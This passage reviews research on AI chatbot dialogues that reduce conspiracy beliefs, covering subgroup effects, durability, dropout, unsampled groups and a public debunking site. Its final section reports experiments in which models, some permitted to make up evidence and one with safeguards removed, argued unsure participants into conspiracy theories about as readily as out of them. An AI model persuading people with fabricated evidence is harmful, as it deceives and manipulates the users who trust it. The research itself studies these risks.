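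The timing matters in practice because attitudes can shift during a conversation. In Costello and colleagues' supplementary Lucid experiment of 2024, trust in AI rose by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale after the debunking dialogue, but the experiment had no control group. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Participants who heard the case for the theory ended up trusting AI more than those who heard the case against it.

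Before the conversation, participants in the GPT-5.2 experiment rated how far they agreed that they had seriously considered whether their belief might be wrong, a rough measure of open-mindedness. The effect was 8.4 points among people who strongly disagreed and 16.7 among people who strongly agreed. The trend was barely significant (p = .045) and was not significant after correction for the number of tests, so it is only weak evidence that more open-minded people were persuaded more.

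Costello and colleagues also asked people about counterarguments they had heard before. Having heard many of them made no detectable difference to the dialogue's effect, but the dialogue lowered belief less among people who thought those counterarguments were weak. The drop was 9.4 points for people one standard deviation above average in rating them weak, compared with 16.4 points for people one standard deviation below. Perhaps people who rated them weak tend to dismiss evidence, or perhaps their theories were harder to refute. This result, too, was no longer significant after correction.

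### Age, education, party and gender

In the causal forest, age was the most important trait in Study 1 and the third most important in Study 2, behind the two kinds of trust. But the ranking doesn't show whether the dialogues worked better on older or younger people. Age can also rank higher because it has many more possible values than a seven-point scale, which gives the trees more places to split. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the effect changed by only −0.4 points per standard deviation of age (−3.3 to 2.5).

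The same experiment found no significant difference by education, religiosity or party, but it could not rule out differences large enough to matter. The effect was 2.6 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of education, with an interval from 5.3 points smaller to 0.1 larger. It was 4.5 points smaller for Republicans than for Democrats, with an interval from 10.2 points smaller to 1.2 larger. In the 2024 regression, neither education nor political orientation was consistently related to the size of the effect, which makes large differences less likely.

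Gender was the only demographic trait with a significant result. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the effect was 17.3 points among women and 8.9 among men, and the difference remained significant after correction for the 12 tests Costello and colleagues ran. But in the earlier experiments, the difference was only 0.1 points in Study 1 (−5.0 to 5.3) and 1.0 in Study 2 (−2.9 to 4.9). The researchers decline to interpret the result, which seems right. Averaged across the three experiments, weighted by their precision, the effect is about 2.5 points larger among women (−0.2 to 5.2).

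## How long did the change last, and whom did the studies miss?

All of these group differences come from ratings people gave within minutes of the conversation. There is much less evidence on how long the change lasted. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues recontacted only Study 1 participants, who rated their focal conspiracy again after 10 days and after two months.

### Was the effect still there two months later?

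On average, belief in the debunking group barely changed after the conversation. Between the end of the dialogue and the two-month follow-up, it changed by 0.03 points (95% interval −2.24 to 2.31). For the 10-day follow-up, the paper reports a change of 0.63 points with an interval from −2.72 to 1.46. The midpoint of that interval is −0.63, so the printed estimate seems to be missing a minus sign. Either way, the change is under a point, and even the ends of the intervals are small compared with a treatment effect of 16.8 points.

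These are the figures published in 2024. Costello and colleagues give no new follow-up estimates in their description of the corrected data, though the accompanying abstract still says that the effect remained after two months.

Costello and colleagues report losing 14% of participants in the main text of the 2024 paper, but their methods section gives about 16% at 10 days and 32% at two months, when 529 people took part. Assuming that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, they estimated an effect of 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9). A 14% loss should reduce the 16.8-point effect to about 14.4, and a 32% loss to about 11.4, so it isn't clear which dropout rate they used. At either rate, about two-thirds of the effect or more would remain under this fairly pessimistic assumption.

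Dropout would be a bigger problem if persuaded people were more likely to return. The debunking and control groups had almost the same dropout rate, and in the debunking group, those who returned had started with about the same level of belief as those who didn't. But the paper doesn't report the more important comparison, which is whether those who returned had lost more of their belief during the conversation than those who didn't.

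Stable belief in the debunking group also doesn't prove that the treatment effect lasted, because the control group's belief may fall in the meantime, as it did in the experiment on antisemitic theories. The 2024 paper compares the two groups at two months for other well-known theories that participants had believed at the start. Right after the conversation, belief in these had fallen by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group. Two months later, the groups still differed by 5.3 points (2.3 to 8.4). If the effect lasted this well for theories the AI hadn't argued against, it probably lasted for the focal conspiracy too.

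Nobody appears to have tested whether the change lasted as well for committed or distrustful people as for others. Costello and colleagues' follow-up model includes only the participant's group and the time of the rating. They can't test belief importance, the measure of commitment most clearly linked to a smaller effect, because they asked about it only in Study 2 and recontacted only people from Study 1. They could use their data to test prior belief, general conspiracy mindset and trust in AI, but only about 320 of the people who returned at two months had had the debunking dialogue, so the most conspiratorial tenth would be about 30 people.

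### Theories about events still in the news

Sceptics have had decades to collect evidence against the older conspiracy theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the dialogues on theories that were only days old. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the killing of political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The events were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the researchers gave Google's Gemini models a list of confirmed facts, debunked rumours and open questions.

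In the Trump experiment, the debunking dialogue lowered people's belief in their own theory about the event by 7.0 points more than the control dialogue did. In the Kirk experiment, the difference was 7.5 points. The debunking dialogue also lowered belief more than a static fact sheet did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points in the Kirk experiment.

These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 study. One obvious reason is that the model had less evidence to present. Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on facts and urged caution more than it did with older theories. The samples also differ, because the researchers kept people whose prior belief was below 50. They included people whose written answers were only possibly conspiratorial, and in the Trump experiment these people's agreement that there had been a cover-up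 averaged 48.5 out of 100.

Firm believers were no harder to persuade. Prior belief made no detectable difference to the effect in the Trump experiment, and in the Kirk experiment the effect was about 1.6 points larger for each additional 10 points of prior belief (p = .035). The effect didn't differ reliably by party in either experiment.

The follow-ups can't show whether the original change lasted, because the researchers asked about different events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the authorities found a gunman hiding on his property. Of the original believers, 270 answered questions about this second incident. Those who had taken part in the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48, 0.29 to 0.78).

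The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger and preregistered, and its results were weaker. Costello and colleagues asked 872 of the original believers about a shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. The dialogue had made no detectable difference to their suspicions about it (−0.5 points, −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned. If the dialogues make people more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory, the effect is probably small.

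### How many people stopped believing?

Most people who had the debunking dialogue still leaned towards their theory afterwards or were undecided. In Study 1, 27.4% ended below 50, the midpoint of the scale. *Just the Facts* counted only people who had started above 50, since someone who starts at exactly 50 can fall below the midpoint by moving a single point.

| Experiment | Ended below 50 after debunking dialogue | Ended below 50 after control dialogue |
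|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (as published in 2024) | 27.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4 experiment in *Just the Facts* | 16.5% | no control group |
| GPT-5.2 experiment in *Just the Facts* | 23.1% | 1.5% |

A brief conversation led about a fifth of believers to think their theory was probably false, which is still impressive given how rarely this happened in the control groups. But the midpoint is a crude cutoff, since it counts someone who goes from 52 to 48 as having stopped believing, but not someone who goes from 100 to 55.

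The GPT-4 experiment also gives an idea of how unevenly the change was spread. Straight after the second rating, Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive, and asked everyone else why they hadn't been persuaded. The researchers analysed 1,058 of these answers from the versions of the dialogue that used evidence: 584 from people whose belief had fallen and 474, or 45%, from people whose belief had stayed the same or risen.

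Across these versions, belief fell by about 11.5 points on average. If belief didn't fall in 45% of participants, the average fall among the other 55% must have been at least 21 points. Nearly half of participants therefore didn't become less confident at all, and a good many of the rest changed their minds substantially, rather than everyone losing a little confidence.

### Why were the others not convinced?

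People whose belief hadn't fallen complained that the AI was untrustworthy or biased, or that its answers lacked depth or didn't contain enough evidence. About 11% of them also said something good about it. Of the people whose belief fell by 20 points or less, 22% criticised the AI, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell further.

Costello and colleagues take these answers as further support for the importance of evidence. The answers are consistent with that view, but are weak evidence against the idea that people hold on to conspiracy theories because they need them. Someone who rejects a good argument because the theory is comforting will rarely say so, and may not know it. They are more likely to call the argument thin or the source biased. The complaints about bias do fit the finding that people with less trust in AI changed their minds less.

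### Who never took part?

The writing task and attention checks removed people who might well have responded differently. Study 2 also turned away 339 people for using a phone, out of the 2,972 who opened the survey. On Lucid, only 211 of 901 people passed the attention checks and began the conversation. These checks improve the data, but the published effects are for people who will read and write for half an hour, and a treatment made up of several long messages can't do much for people who don't read them.

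Others left during the conversation. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking dialogue and 3 dropped out of the control dialogue. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the dropout rates were 5.1% for the debunking dialogue and 2.4% for the control. If the people who quit most disliked being contradicted, leaving them out would exaggerate the effect. Costello and colleagues therefore reran the analysis of the GPT-5.2 experiment as if nobody who quit had changed their mind. The effect was still 12.5 points, because too few people had quit to change the average much.

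The participants also differed from the American public in education and religion. In the two experiments in *Just the Facts*, 56% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and 45% were Christian, compared with 62%. The extra graduates probably don't inflate the results, since more educated people in the GPT-5.2 experiment changed their minds slightly less, if anything.

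A more serious gap, which Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, is that they hadn't tested the dialogues on people who take part in conspiracy groups or attend their events. Many of their participants were completely certain of their theory, but they didn't necessarily have friends, status or an income that depended on it. The effects were smaller among people who rated their theory as very important, or whose friends and family nearly all agreed with it, which suggests that they would be smaller still among active members. How much smaller can only be guessed, because it would mean extrapolating well beyond the data.

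Getting entrenched believers to talk to a chatbot may be harder than persuading them. Participants signed up for a paid survey without knowing that it was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, so the sample wasn't limited to people who wanted to debate their beliefs. But outside an experiment nobody pays believers to finish the conversation, and Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to start one.

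Everyone in the 2024 study was American. The COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues included people from the UK, but that does little to show whether the method works elsewhere, because it depends on what people think of American technology companies and on how accurate a model is about local events. The dialogues might work less well where officials endorse a conspiracy theory, or where governments conspire often enough to make suspicion reasonable.

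### Visitors to the public site

The debunkbot.com data come from people who weren't paid to take part. Dollman found that 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain (the total is 101% because of rounding). The most common result, at 9%, was to start and finish at 100. Another 6% started and finished at 0, so their certainty couldn't have fallen.

Without a control group, the 17% cannot be distinguished from chance variation in people's ratings, so it does not show that the dialogue can backfire. The site also attracts people who are joking or who want to beat the AI. It invites visitors to test their beliefs against an AI, which Dollman thinks sounds slightly antagonistic, as though changing your mind meant losing.

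The site's visitors don't fill the gap left by the paid samples either. More of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma, and Dollman calls them "preposterously educated". About 68% identified with or leaned towards the Democrats and 11.5% towards the Republicans, and 89% were white. Most people who opened the site never finished the conversation, and about a third of those who finished kept their data private. Dollman points out that researchers would most like to study the people suspicious enough to withhold their data.

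### People who were unsure

The 2024 study also left out most people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues recruited such people for four experiments in which models argued for or against a theory. The 3,996 participants, all Americans, had rated their theory between 25 and 75, and the researchers randomly assigned the side each participant heard. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to make up evidence.

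| Model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

With most of these models, unsure people moved towards a conspiracy theory about as readily as away from it. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, partly because it then sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it.

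These results complicate the explanation that the dialogues work because people respond to evidence. People seem to respond to what looks like evidence, but they can't easily check it in a short conversation. Truth may still have had some advantage. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more in the intended direction when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

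Costello and colleagues fitted a causal forest to the combined data from the four experiments to find out who was most persuadable. Because there was no control dialogue, they estimated how much a person's expected belief would differ between hearing the case for the theory and hearing the case against it. This difference averaged 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable.

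Trust in AI mattered most. The gap between the two directions was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of trust. If that splits evenly, it is 2.7 points in each direction, close to the 3.4 points per standard deviation among the conspiracy believers in the three pooled experiments. People who trust AI seem to be easier to persuade in general, whether or not the AI is right. People who used AI often were harder to persuade (4.2 points less per standard deviation), so familiarity with AI and trust in it seem to have opposite effects.

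More educated people changed their beliefs slightly less. Women's beliefs shifted about 4 points more than men's when the model argued against the theory, but not detectably more when it argued in favour. This makes the small gender difference in the earlier experiments a little more credible. Political views, religiosity, race and age were not reliably associated with how much people's beliefs changed.

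The researchers couldn't ethically leave people with beliefs the AI had talked them into, so they followed every conversation that promoted a theory with one that corrected its false claims. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Because the correction came straight away, the experiments can't show how long the raised belief would have lasted without it.
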